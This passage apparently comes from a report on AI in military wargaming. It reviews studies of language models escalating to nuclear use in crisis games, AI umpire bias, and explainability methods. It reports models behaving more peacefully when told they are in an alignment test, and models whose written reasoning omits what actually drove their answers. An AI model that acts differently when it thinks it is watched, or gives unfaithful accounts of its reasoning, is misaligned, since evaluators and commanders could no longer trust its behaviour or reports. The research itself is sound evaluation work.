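| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The 95 per cent figure, which made headlines, may overstate how often players fired a weapon. It appears to cover every action with a value of 450 or more. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, only threaten cities, so a player that jumped straight to one of them would count as having used tactical weapons.

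Strategic nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule escalated it. The 14 per cent figure is therefore misleading if quoted as the model's own preference, although a commander may find little comfort in the distinction, since real crises have accidents too.

Opponents de-escalated after nuclear-level actions only a quarter of the time. No model in any game chose any of the eight concessions on the list, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most conciliatory move any model made was to pull its forces back to where they had started.

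Deadlines reversed the results for Claude and GPT-5.2. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude beat every rival and GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 won most of its games and Claude lost most. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between the two threats against cities).

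In one of these games, GPT-5.2 faced the overthrow of its government by turn 20. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional offensive. Gemini treated this as more evidence that GPT-5.2's threats went further than its actions, and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

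A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. The evidence that time pressure caused the change is weaker, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, including one about a coup and one about an imminent nuclear attack. GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from only four games against other models.

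### Three explanations of escalation

Payne finds that the models themselves are the main cause. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that this restraint fails when the model would otherwise be certain to lose. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

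Other games show that the choice of model matters. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations in which models chose what to attack. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on. On Drinkall's scale, the average civilian toll of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single question about targeting would not have revealed this change.

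Panda and Reddie look further back, to the texts the models learned from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Their private doubts rarely reach the public record, so a model would learn mostly from the threats.

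This is plausible but hard to test. Rivera and colleagues suggested much the same in 2024 and called for experiments. Their results for GPT-4-Base, the model they tested with the least training beyond the raw text, are weak evidence for it. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of that model's actions, and it once gave its reason as "We have it! Let's use it." But two of the 27 actions on the menu are nuclear attacks, so a player that picked at random would also choose one about 7 per cent of the time if its country had the weapons. The model may have been choosing without much purpose rather than favouring attack.

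League and Dawson suspect that the design of a game affects how far AI players escalate. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third case, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each case had only a few runs.

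The rules of Payne's game fit this explanation well. After each turn, the side with the higher action on the scale gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player that makes a concession while its opponent keeps fighting will lose territory, which may be why no model made one. Threats against cities also earn more territory once either side has used a nuclear weapon. The players did not see the numbers, but they saw the result of each turn and could learn which actions gained territory.

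Some of the briefings also encourage nuclear use. In the scenario about an imminent attack, the players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war in this scenario, the only time a model did so. But the briefing alone did not determine the models' choices, since Claude received it in another game and at one point de-escalated after reasoning that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack.

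Rivera and colleagues had already tried removing the countries' goals. GPT-3.5 then took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but there was no clear difference for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, which had taken few or none to begin with. Average escalation scores did not change significantly for any of the three models. Goals probably matter, but more for some models than others.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the same game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and found that simple changes made it escalate less. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and ended nuclear use. They conclude that calls to restrict language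 models in national security are premature.

One small model and ten runs per setting are limited evidence for that conclusion. The game also doesn't measure whether a country achieves its aims, so nobody can tell whether the calmer player played better or simply gave way. But the temperature result casts doubt on the original study's comparisons between models. That study ran Llama-2-Chat at a temperature of 0.5 and the others at 1, which may partly explain Llama's low score.

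The three explanations can all be partly right. A model may pick up a habit of making threats from its training texts and lose some of it in later training, and then a goal or a deadline may bring it back. A defence ministry needs to know how much each contributes, because the remedies differ. A designer can change the goal by rewriting a paragraph, but if the cause is the model, the ministry may need a different model.

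### How to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a single model, so that an update cannot change the player halfway through. They would vary whether the players choose moves from a menu or write them freely, and whether the players set their own goals or receive them from the game. That gives four versions, and they expect to need a few hundred runs in all.

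Suppose researchers run each version of the game 100 times. If players use nuclear weapons in 10 per cent of games when they set their own goals and in 70 per cent when the game sets goals for them, and the menu makes no difference, then the goal is the main cause. If nuclear use is high only when a menu offers it, the menu is the cause. The difference between two versions would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, so effects this large would be easy to detect, but small ones could be missed.

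If nuclear use is high in all four versions, the cause lies in the model, its training texts or something about the scenario. The experiment could not distinguish between these causes, because it keeps all three the same. League and Dawson want to repeat the work with other models later, which would show whether the result holds more widely. It would not isolate the effect of the training texts, since models from different companies differ in nearly everything. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation properly would require two models that differ only in their training texts. A cheaper first step would be to give one model extra training on accounts of how crises ended peacefully.

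### One sentence about testing

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) found that adding a single sentence can change a model's attitude to war. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country that was deciding whether to start a full-scale war, and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. Five facts could each be low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times without the extra sentence and ten times with it, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

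The sentence was "You are tested for alignment with human values", where alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values. When it was included, average willingness to start the war fell by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. It fell for every model, by about 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by almost 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which then answered zero nearly every time.

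The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12, because success and support at home counted for less. The influence of civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

A tester who tells a model that it is in a safety test may see a more peaceful player than a headquarters will get later. Mentioning the test could also distort a game about deterrence, which works partly by making an attacker doubt that it can win. If the mention makes the AI attacker pay less attention to its chances of winning, deterrence will seem less effective in the game than it otherwise would.

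A rating is not a move in a game, and a real briefing is unlikely to contain such a blunt sentence. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But other details can reveal that a scenario is a game, and models can sometimes recognise a test without being told. A sensible precaution is to run the same scenario under several framings, such as an exercise, a safety test and a real crisis, and to report all the results. Similar behaviour under each framing makes it more likely that the player would act the same way in a real headquarters, while differences help the tester identify wording to leave out of the briefing.

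### Reciting history

A language model that appears to be planning a strategy may sometimes be repeating what it memorized in training. The AI-played France that always invaded Russia in 1812 was apparently repeating what Napoleon did. League and Dawson connect this with research from MIT and Boston University, which found that language models do worse at a task when its usual assumptions change. A model may do well on the familiar version because it was trained on the answer many times.

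League and Dawson propose finding where a model stops reciting history by starting with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly and then changing it step by step. In one version France might have lost half its army in Spain, and in another Russia might be its ally. A player that responds to the situation should call off the invasion at some point. They expect this to happen sooner if the model receives more detail about the state of the game.

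Historical games can make an AI player seem to understand more than it does. A model trained on accounts of the 1812 campaign can reproduce Napoleon's moves, and an observer may mistake this for insight into how he thought. Invented countries reduce the problem but do not remove it. Readers of Cold War history will recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev in the leaders of Payne's State Alpha and State Beta. Alpha's president is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak, and Beta's party leader has humble origins and a taste for dramatic gestures.

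Payne replies that the models did not repeat the Cold War, which ended without a nuclear exchange, and that they behaved very differently from one another when given the same leaders and story. This is a good argument that they were not copying events, but a less convincing one that they were not copying books. Cold War strategists wrote at length about limited nuclear strikes that no government ever carried out, and a model that repeated their arguments would play much as Claude did.

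In a game about a future war, an AI commander has no historical record to repeat, but it might follow the usual plot of published accounts, such as the many that think tanks have written about a war over Taiwan. Designers could check for this as League and Dawson would for 1812, by changing a fact the usual plot depends on and seeing whether the AI changes course.

### Model umpires

In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 was the umpire whichever model was playing, because it was cheaper than GPT-4. Its summaries went to all eight countries, so a mistake or an overdramatic phrase in them could influence every country's next move. The researchers expected the choice of umpire to make little difference. Epstein's experiment, in which AI umpires sometimes reversed their own rulings, gives some reason to doubt that.

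One ruling from that experiment shows how easily an outcome can change. A player attempted something with a claimed 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10 on a 20-sided die. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the strength of the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the attempt succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same attempt failed.

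Such changes can disappear in the totals. A panel of four AI umpires reversed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these reversals mostly cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and a sponsor who compared only the totals would think that the two methods almost agreed.

How much this matters depends on how many rulings a conclusion rests on. One of the exercise's findings depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every method Epstein tried, except that one umpire's repeat run overturned it in a single game. Another depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time an umpire ruled again. Epstein recommends that designers publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion. Readers could then see which findings depend on only a few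 rulings and examine those rulings themselves.

The umpires' answers were little help in choosing which rulings to examine. Panel members could answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Their disagreement was no guide either, because they departed from the rulebook's outcome about as often when they nearly agreed as when they were far apart.

A consistent rulebook can also be unfair. The one in this exercise sets the target roll from the player's own estimate of success. Before any adjustment for arguments, a player who claims a 60 per cent chance needs a 9 or higher, while one who claims 90 per cent needs only a 3 or higher, so the players who exaggerate most gain the most. An umpire that assesses the claim independently can counter this, but its rulings are less predictable.

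An AI umpire can have its own biases. Epstein cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured longer answers and text they had written themselves. If one model both plays Red and umpires, Red may gain an unintended advantage. Epstein avoided this problem by using scripted players, but it could easily arise in the all-machine games that some laboratories now offer.

Designers can test a language-model umpire for favouritism by swapping the names of the two sides and asking for the same rulings again. They also need to repeat the rulings without the swap, because some outcomes will change anyway. If the swap changes 15 per cent of outcomes and the plain repeat changes 14, the totals provide almost no evidence about favouritism. The designers should then check which side the changes help. If most of them help whichever side is called Blue, the umpire is biased despite the similar totals.

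## What an explanation is, and which ones can be had

Swapping the names of the two sides can show that an AI umpire is biased, but not why it ruled as it did. The same problem arises with any tool that recommends a plan. A commander who asks "why?" may want to know why the tool chose the plan or why the plan would work, and a good answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

### A feint to the north

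Suppose a tool recommends that a landing force send 12 ships on a feint to the north while the rest of the fleet lands in the south. It scores each simulated battle by giving 10 points for a victory and subtracting 1 for each ship lost. Over 1,000 battles, the feint wins 70 per cent of the time and loses three ships on average, for an average score of 4. A direct attack wins 72 per cent of the time but loses six ships on average, for a score of 1.2. The commander wants to know why splitting the fleet is worthwhile.

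Four terms describe what the commander might get:

- **Traceability** is a record of the inputs, decisions and events behind a result, so that someone can follow it afterwards.
- **Transparency** means that people can see the tool's working parts, such as its code, its data and the numbers in its neural network.
- **Interpretability** means that a person can follow how those parts turn a situation into a recommendation.
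- **A faithful explanation** is an account of a result that names what in fact produced it, not only something plausible.

A tool can have some of these qualities without the others. A neural network whose numbers are all published, for example, is transparent but not interpretable.

In this invented case, the commander doesn't yet know why the feint works. It works only because the simulated enemy sends its reserve to any sector where it detects more than ten ships, which leaves the southern beach weakly defended.

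| What the commander receives | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log | The enemy detected 12 ships in the north at 05:40, and its reserve left the south at 06:10 | Whether the ships caused the move |
| The code | The tool's neural network, and thousands of lines of simulation code | Which few lines matter |
| A readable rule | More than ten ships in a sector will draw the reserve there | Whether a real enemy would do the same |
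| A what-if comparison | With the reserve held in the south, the feint wins 55 per cent of the time and loses six ships | What makes the reserve move |
| A written rationale | "The feint exploits the enemy's fear of losing the northern port" | Whether that fear played any part |

The rationale is the easiest explanation to read, but it is false. The simulated enemy responds to the number of ships, whether or not they threaten the port. A commander who believed the rationale might send only eight ships to threaten the port, and the reserve would not move.

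### Rules that analysts could read

In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, built computer players whose reasons people could read. They were part of the RAND Strategy Assessment System and could stand in for Soviet or US leaders in a war-game. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how an analyst made one. The analyst first wrote a short essay about the leader's world view and temperament, then filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. Because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave, the team planned several "Ivans", and several American "Sams" to oppose them.

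The analyst then turned this picture into a large number of if-then rules. For example, if NATO mobilised, Ivan would treat this as warning of a conventional war in Europe. Other rules combined such judgements into broader ones about the current situation, its prospects and its risks, which the program used to choose a war plan. Before acting on the plan, the program could test it by projecting the conflict forward.

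RAND wrote the rules in a language called Rand-Abel, which used English-like sentences and decision tables. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes similar rules for the commanders below the national leadership. People could read the rules and the computer ran the same text, so a rule was a faithful explanation of any decision it produced. If the simulated enemy in the feint worked this way, the commander could find the ten-ship rule, change the number to 20 and see whether the feint still won.

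Finding the right rule was harder. Davis (1988), in the user's manual *Explanation Mechanisms for Knowledge-Based Models in the RAND Strategy Assessment System*, warned that users were often limited by their sense of where to look. A high assessment of risk might depend on several lower judgements, each depending on others. Users had to understand the model from the top down before its explanations helped them much.

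RAND also built explanation tools for another rule language, ROSIE. *An explanation facility for the ROSIE knowledge engineering language* (Florman, Kipps and colleagues, 1986) reports that these tools could show how the system had reached a conclusion, why it had asked for a piece of information, and how a rule had got into the system. A rule's history matters in a war-game because an officer may accept a rule that came from intelligence reports but doubt one that a programmer added to stop the simulation from crashing.

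Davis and colleagues acknowledged that no expert could supply rules proven by experience, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. The explanation of Ivan's decision accurately described the program, whether or not Ivan resembled any real Soviet leader.

### Writing a learned policy as a program

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such rules, but researchers can try to extract some by fitting a short program that imitates the trained neural network. For the landing, the program might send ships north whenever the enemy reserve is near the southern beach and the fleet can spare them. Unlike a log of one battle, the program would show the staff what the tool would do in other situations, and they could check it for unacceptable orders before anyone used it.

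*Human-readable Programs As Actors Of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-moderated Evolution* warns that a program extracted by imitating a network may perform significantly worse than the original network. It proposes building the program during training instead. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones, with the help of neural networks that estimate the value of each action.

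Even a close imitation can give the wrong reason for a particular plan. Suppose the program makes the same choice as the network 95 per cent of the time, and its mismatches are independent. In a battle with 40 decisions, the two will agree on every decision only 13 per cent of the time. The program describes a player similar to the network, so the commander can't be sure that it explains why the network recommended the feint.

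The commander can avoid this problem by discarding the network and using the program to make the plan. The program's rules are then the real cause of the choices in the plan, though it may perform worse than the network. A staff might reasonably accept a plan that wins 65 per cent of its battles instead of 70 if they can read every rule behind it. This advantage shrinks as the program grows, since an officer would find 2,000 nested conditions little easier to understand than a neural network.

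Dividing a policy into levels, as in the air-combat programs described earlier, gives a cruder kind of insight. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) presents this division as a way to make the system explainable. The division can at least help engineers locate a fault. If the learned commander gave a sensible order but the aircraft still flew into a missile, they should look at the flying policy first.

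### Splitting the score

A program can also learn a separate prediction for each kind of reward. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total score it expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + …,

with one term for victory, one for lost ships and so on. For the feint the terms are 7.0 for victory and −3.0 for losses. For the direct attack they are 7.2 and −6.0.

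Unlike the totals, these four numbers show that the tool rates the feint higher because it saves ships, even though it is slightly less likely to win. A commander who must take the beach whatever the losses should choose the direct attack. A similar breakdown would also have shown where AGAMOTTO's squads got their 8 points without killing anyone.

The numbers don't show why the program predicts fewer ship losses, and they give no information about the reserve. They are also predictions, so a badly trained program will give a misleading breakdown of a bad recommendation.

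*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this method on 124 people without expertise in AI, who tried to work out how a program played a simple strategy game. The researchers compared four conditions: no added explanation, bars showing the parts of the expected score, maps showing which parts of the screen the program attended to, and both together. Only the people who saw both bars and maps understood the program significantly better than those given no added explanation. With about 31 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the bars or the maps alone. Still, it gives little reason to expect an untrained officer to understand a tool from a single chart.

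### Changing one thing

What-if runs come closest to showing what causes a result. Analysts can find out why the feint works by keeping the plan fixed and changing the battle, for example by holding the reserve in the south. They test why the tool recommended the feint by changing the situation they give it, perhaps placing the reserve farther from the beach, and asking for a new recommendation. The two answers can differ, because a tool may recommend a good plan for a bad reason.

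The analysts need enough runs to separate an effect from luck. When they hold the reserve in place, the feint's win rate falls from 70 to 55 per cent. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the fall is very unlikely to be luck. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 15 points, so a fall of this size could easily be luck.

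Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the simulated enemy moves its reserve if it either sees more than ten ships or hears heavy radio traffic, and both are present. Analysts who remove only the ships or only the radio traffic will find that the reserve still moves, and may wrongly conclude that neither matters. They would have to remove both to find out, and a scenario with ten possible causes has 45 such pairs.

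Comparisons are also useful when the tool changes. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied people who gave feedback to a learning program and then judged whether the updated version was better. Feedback can make a program worse, and this is hard to see from a few ordinary examples of its play. In their controlled study, demonstrations chosen to contrast the versions helped people detect the worse ones and adjust their trust. A headquarters could do the same after each software release by reviewing the scenarios in which the old and new versions recommend different plans.

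### Explaining an enemy plan

Chance, Pender and colleagues at Frazer-Nash, a British consultancy, tried to explain plans that a program had made for the enemy. They did the research for a Ministry of Defence project on machine-speed command and reported it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper for NATO's modelling and simulation group. Their tool used reinforcement learning to find the enemy (Red) plans most dangerous to a Blue commander.

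In the air scenario, Blue armour advanced on two bridges behind six surface-to-air missile systems, and Red had to destroy the armour before it captured the bridges. After about 16 hours of training and testing, the program won 91 per cent of its campaigns as Red, compared with 27 per cent for a human-written plan. To find out how it won, the researchers then used a heat map of where each unit spent its time and a tool that played back whole battles.

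The map showed Red fighters gathering in the south-west, where Blue strike aircraft were heading to attack a satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues concluded that the program had learned to protect the station because it gave a periodic view of the whole battlefield. The playback showed Red aircraft waiting just outside the range of Blue's missiles until they could attack the missile systems together.

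Both tools leave the reader to supply the reasons. Dorsch and Moll (2025), who reviewed research on explaining reinforcement learning, call such explanations supportive, as opposed to constructive explanations, which state the reasons. Supportive explanations have the advantage of not inventing reasons, though users may invent their own.

In the satellite example, Red's units also earned a point for each Blue unit they destroyed, so the fighters may have gone south-west just to shoot down the aircraft there. The researchers could test this by giving Red the satellite's information whether or not the station survived. If the fighters still went south-west, protecting the station would not be the reason.

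The waiting aircraft need a similar check. The simulation did not model fuel, so they could circle outside missile range indefinitely. A real Red commander might have to attack sooner or with fewer aircraft. Anyone who knew that fuel was missing could spot this problem immediately in the playback, which is a good reason to show battles to people who know the simulator's limits.

Chance and colleagues say the tools gave users a high level of understanding, but report no test with users. The people who drew the conclusions had built the system and knew its rewards. An officer who saw only the heat map might have learned much less.

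### RELAX

Charles River Analytics, one of the SCEPTER contractors, has tested explanations on people. The firm's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* describes RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), its project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The $1.8 million contract is to explain learned plans in terms that operators already use. The firm's engineers are compiling an "explanation dictionary" of these terms and building causal models that connect them with what happens inside the program. For the feint, the dictionary might contain "enemy reserve" and "landing beach", and the causal model would estimate how much each affected the recommendation.

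*FTCN Replay* (2025), from the electronic warfare trade journal JED, reports the results of the user studies. The researchers chose AI agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. They asked users what drove the agents' decisions, and marked the answers against what the researchers knew to be true. Explanations improved these answers, helped people use the agents in the right situations, and increased their trust in the agents. All three results were statistically significant, but JED doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so the improvements could be large or barely noticeable.

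*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an earlier study from the same line of work, in which people played a small StarCraft II game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with a helper that explained itself. Their understanding and results improved with the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. The explanations came last, so practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers first had to overcome "impressively wrong" ideas about how the AI worked.

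The other study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), showed users graphs of how well a program would play in situations similar to the current one, with a short text interpreting them. Users trusted and accepted the program more. A commander could use the same information about the feint to see whether the plan is fragile, for example if it wins 70 per cent of the time in this exact scenario but 40 per cent when the weather or the enemy's position changes slightly.

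Trust is the weakest measure of an explanation's quality among the outcomes in these studies. People should trust a bad agent less once they understand it, and a persuasive but false rationale can raise their trust. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) recommends that researchers measure both what people think of an explanation and what they can do with it, such as finding a fault in an agent's behaviour. RELAX's questions with known answers measure the latter.

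### After-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from an exercise. A team and a facilitator go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why, and what to do differently. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to a program that played a StarCraft II game.

The researchers recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. All of them watched the program lose the same game, which paused at two decisions, and saw the same explanation, a diagram of the future moves the program had considered and its predicted chance of winning after each. Thirty-three of them also went through the review, in which they had to describe what the program had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They also had to finish examining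 one line of the diagram before starting another.

The diagram contained ten faults. The researchers had taken them from real errors the program made and exaggerated the ones that were hard to see. In one fault, the program predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. In another, it gave itself a 99 per cent chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1 per cent chance if it bought two.

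| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The review nearly tripled the share of the ten faults that people found, and it helped with every fault. The paper also says reviewers were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. The groups had identical explanations, so the gain came from how people worked through them.

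Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and over four-fifths of the problems they reported were not among the ten faults. They had up to 40 minutes for each decision. At that pace, reviewing a game with 40 decisions would take almost 27 hours.

This program was also unusually easy to examine, because the diagram came from its actual search for a move. Even so, the diagram showed only five of the 20 actions the program had considered: the two best, the two worst and one from the middle. Khanna and colleagues warn that leaving out too much can make an explanation seem deceptive, while including everything makes a fault very hard to find. They chose five actions for a study of two decisions, and a staff with 1,000 battles to examine would have to leave out far more.

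### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can write a clear rationale for any plan in seconds. To test whether such a rationale is faithful, researchers change something that affects the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning included what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a detailed rationale may still omit something that influenced the answer.

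Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found, more encouragingly, that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written working. The two findings are compatible, because a model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down but may need written steps to work out when three groups of ships will arrive at a beach. An officer therefore has better reason to trust the arithmetic in a model's plan than the model's stated motives for choosing it. Newer models have replaced all of those in the Anthropic study and may behave differently.

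The models in Payne's nuclear crises (2026) wrote 780,000 words of reasoning before making their moves. This text does not by itself show that the writing caused the moves, because a model can pick an action from a list without much reasoning. Some evidence suggests that the writing can matter. When Elbaum and Panter asked a small model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, it escalated much less, although the request alone may have had this effect. Researchers could test whether the written reasoning causes a move by replacing it with different text and letting the model choose again. If the model makes the same move, the original reasoning did not cause it.

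Chupilkin's 2026 experiment would make a good test of models' explanations for military use. Adding one sentence about alignment testing lowered the models' average willingness to start a war by 13 points. A faithful rationale for the lower rating should mention that sentence. If the model writes only about civilian casualties, its explanation is incomplete at best.

Johns Hopkins APL plans for the AI in its war-gaming tool to state its own motives and to infer those of human and AI players from their actions. The inference would use methods from an AI co-pilot that models a pilot's aims. Analysts could check the motives inferred for human players by asking them after the game, though people can misremember their reasons too. For an AI player, analysts would have to use what-if runs, because the player's own account may be no more reliable than the inferred one.

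### Do soldiers need explanations?

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as important for responsible military AI. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that they expect too much of it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or only very simple AI. The user of a missile that homes in on radar signals needs to be able to predict what it will do, and can learn this in training. For systems that are hard to understand, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair them.

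Part of the argument is practical. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanation. If someone does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out what matters and a full one may take too long to read in a battle. Explanations can also look informative when they are not. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program marks the parts of a photograph of a dog that support a given classification. It marks almost the same parts for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

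Wood would rather have soldiers train with one system until they know its habits, as a dog handler does. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, including sniffing for food and sniffing for something to roll in. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart, and an animal psychologist might understand dogs better than Wood does but be worse at predicting this one. Wood fears that armies will treat explanations as a reason to skip this training and put anyone in charge of a system that appears to explain its behavior.

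Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not to the lack of a better account of how the system worked inside.

This argument is persuasive for weapons in battle but weaker for planning tools. A handler gets to know a dog by watching what it does and what happens next, every day. A commander might see a planning tool recommend 500 feints without ever seeing a real landing. Long familiarity would teach the commander what the tool tends to recommend, but very little about whether its advice works in war.

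Planners also have more time than the crew of a cruiser under threat. A staff with a day to examine the feint can hold the reserve in place, read the relevant rule and ask an intelligence officer whether the real enemy counts ships. This is close to troubleshooting, for which Wood agrees explanations are useful. The officer who finds the fault doesn't need to be an engineer, as gamers showed in Khanna and colleagues' study when they spotted impossible soldiers.

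However, Wood's worry about false reassurance applies fully to planning. A procurement office could require an explanation for every recommendation, and a contractor could comply with a fluent paragraph about the northern port.

### What "auditable" means in WarMatrix

In its WarMatrix slides, the U.S. Air Force promises "Auditable Analysis". The feature of the software's first version that comes closest to this is its event log. After GE 26, the Air Force said the system had captured decisions, evidence and analytical outputs, and allowed repeatable adjudication. On this description, "auditable" means traceable, so a reader could find out when the enemy's reserve left the beach and which ships it had detected by then.

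Readers could learn more if adjudication were repeatable, because what-if comparisons depend on it. To repeat a battle exactly, the system would have to save the events, the starting data, the version of each program and the random numbers. An analyst could then change one input and attribute any difference in the result to it. AFSIM also uses models that people wrote, so a specialist with access to the code could eventually trace the reserve's move to the ten-ship rule.

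The AI components are harder to audit. When the reinforcement learning in COA Gen recommends a plan, a log can record the situation, the recommendation and the score, but not why the network produced that plan. When MAGE's language models answer a question, a log can record the question, the documents the model received and the text it generated. An auditor could check that text against the events and catch a false statement about where the reserve went, but would have to rerun the battle with nine ships in the north to check a claim about why it went there.

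## Whether fast results are right

Rerunning the landing with nine ships can show why the simulated reserve moved, but not whether a real reserve would move. Running the simulation faster or more often would not show that either.

### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Precision is how closely repeated estimates agree with one another, and accuracy is how close they are to the truth. Suppose a plan for defending the strait wins 700 of 1,000 simulated battles. The standard error of its win rate is

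√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.45 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the analyst can report a win rate of 70 per cent, give or take 2.8 points. With 100,000 runs the margin falls to about 0.28 points.

Suppose someone entered the wrong hit rate for the defenders' missiles, which raised the win rate by 15 points. With the correct hit rate, the plan would win 55 per cent of the time. The interval from 1,000 runs is 67.2 to 72.8 per cent, and the one from 100,000 runs is 69.7 to 70.3. Neither contains 55, though the narrower one looks more trustworthy. Combined with the sampling error, the wrong hit rate gives a typical miss of √(15² + 1.45²) ≈ 15.07 points after 1,000 runs and 15.00 after 100,000, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point for 99,000 extra runs.

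The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for weapons tests, requires testers to estimate both random error ("statistical" uncertainty) and constant error ("systematic" uncertainty).

A constant error does less harm when an analyst only wants to know which of two plans is better. If a wrong hit rate adds 15 points to both plans' scores, the difference between them is still right. But if it adds 15 points to a plan that relies on missiles and three to a plan that relies on submarines, the difference is off by 12 points in favor of the missile plan.

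A language model that plays the enemy leader in 1,000 games is like the butcher's scale in League and Dawson's example. If the leader backs down in 30 per cent of the games, the margin of error is again 2.8 points, but it applies to the model's behaviour, not a real leader's. Human players are biased too, but their biases differ, so averaging over several groups removes some of them. Every copy of a model has the same biases, which can only be found by comparing its results with something outside the model.

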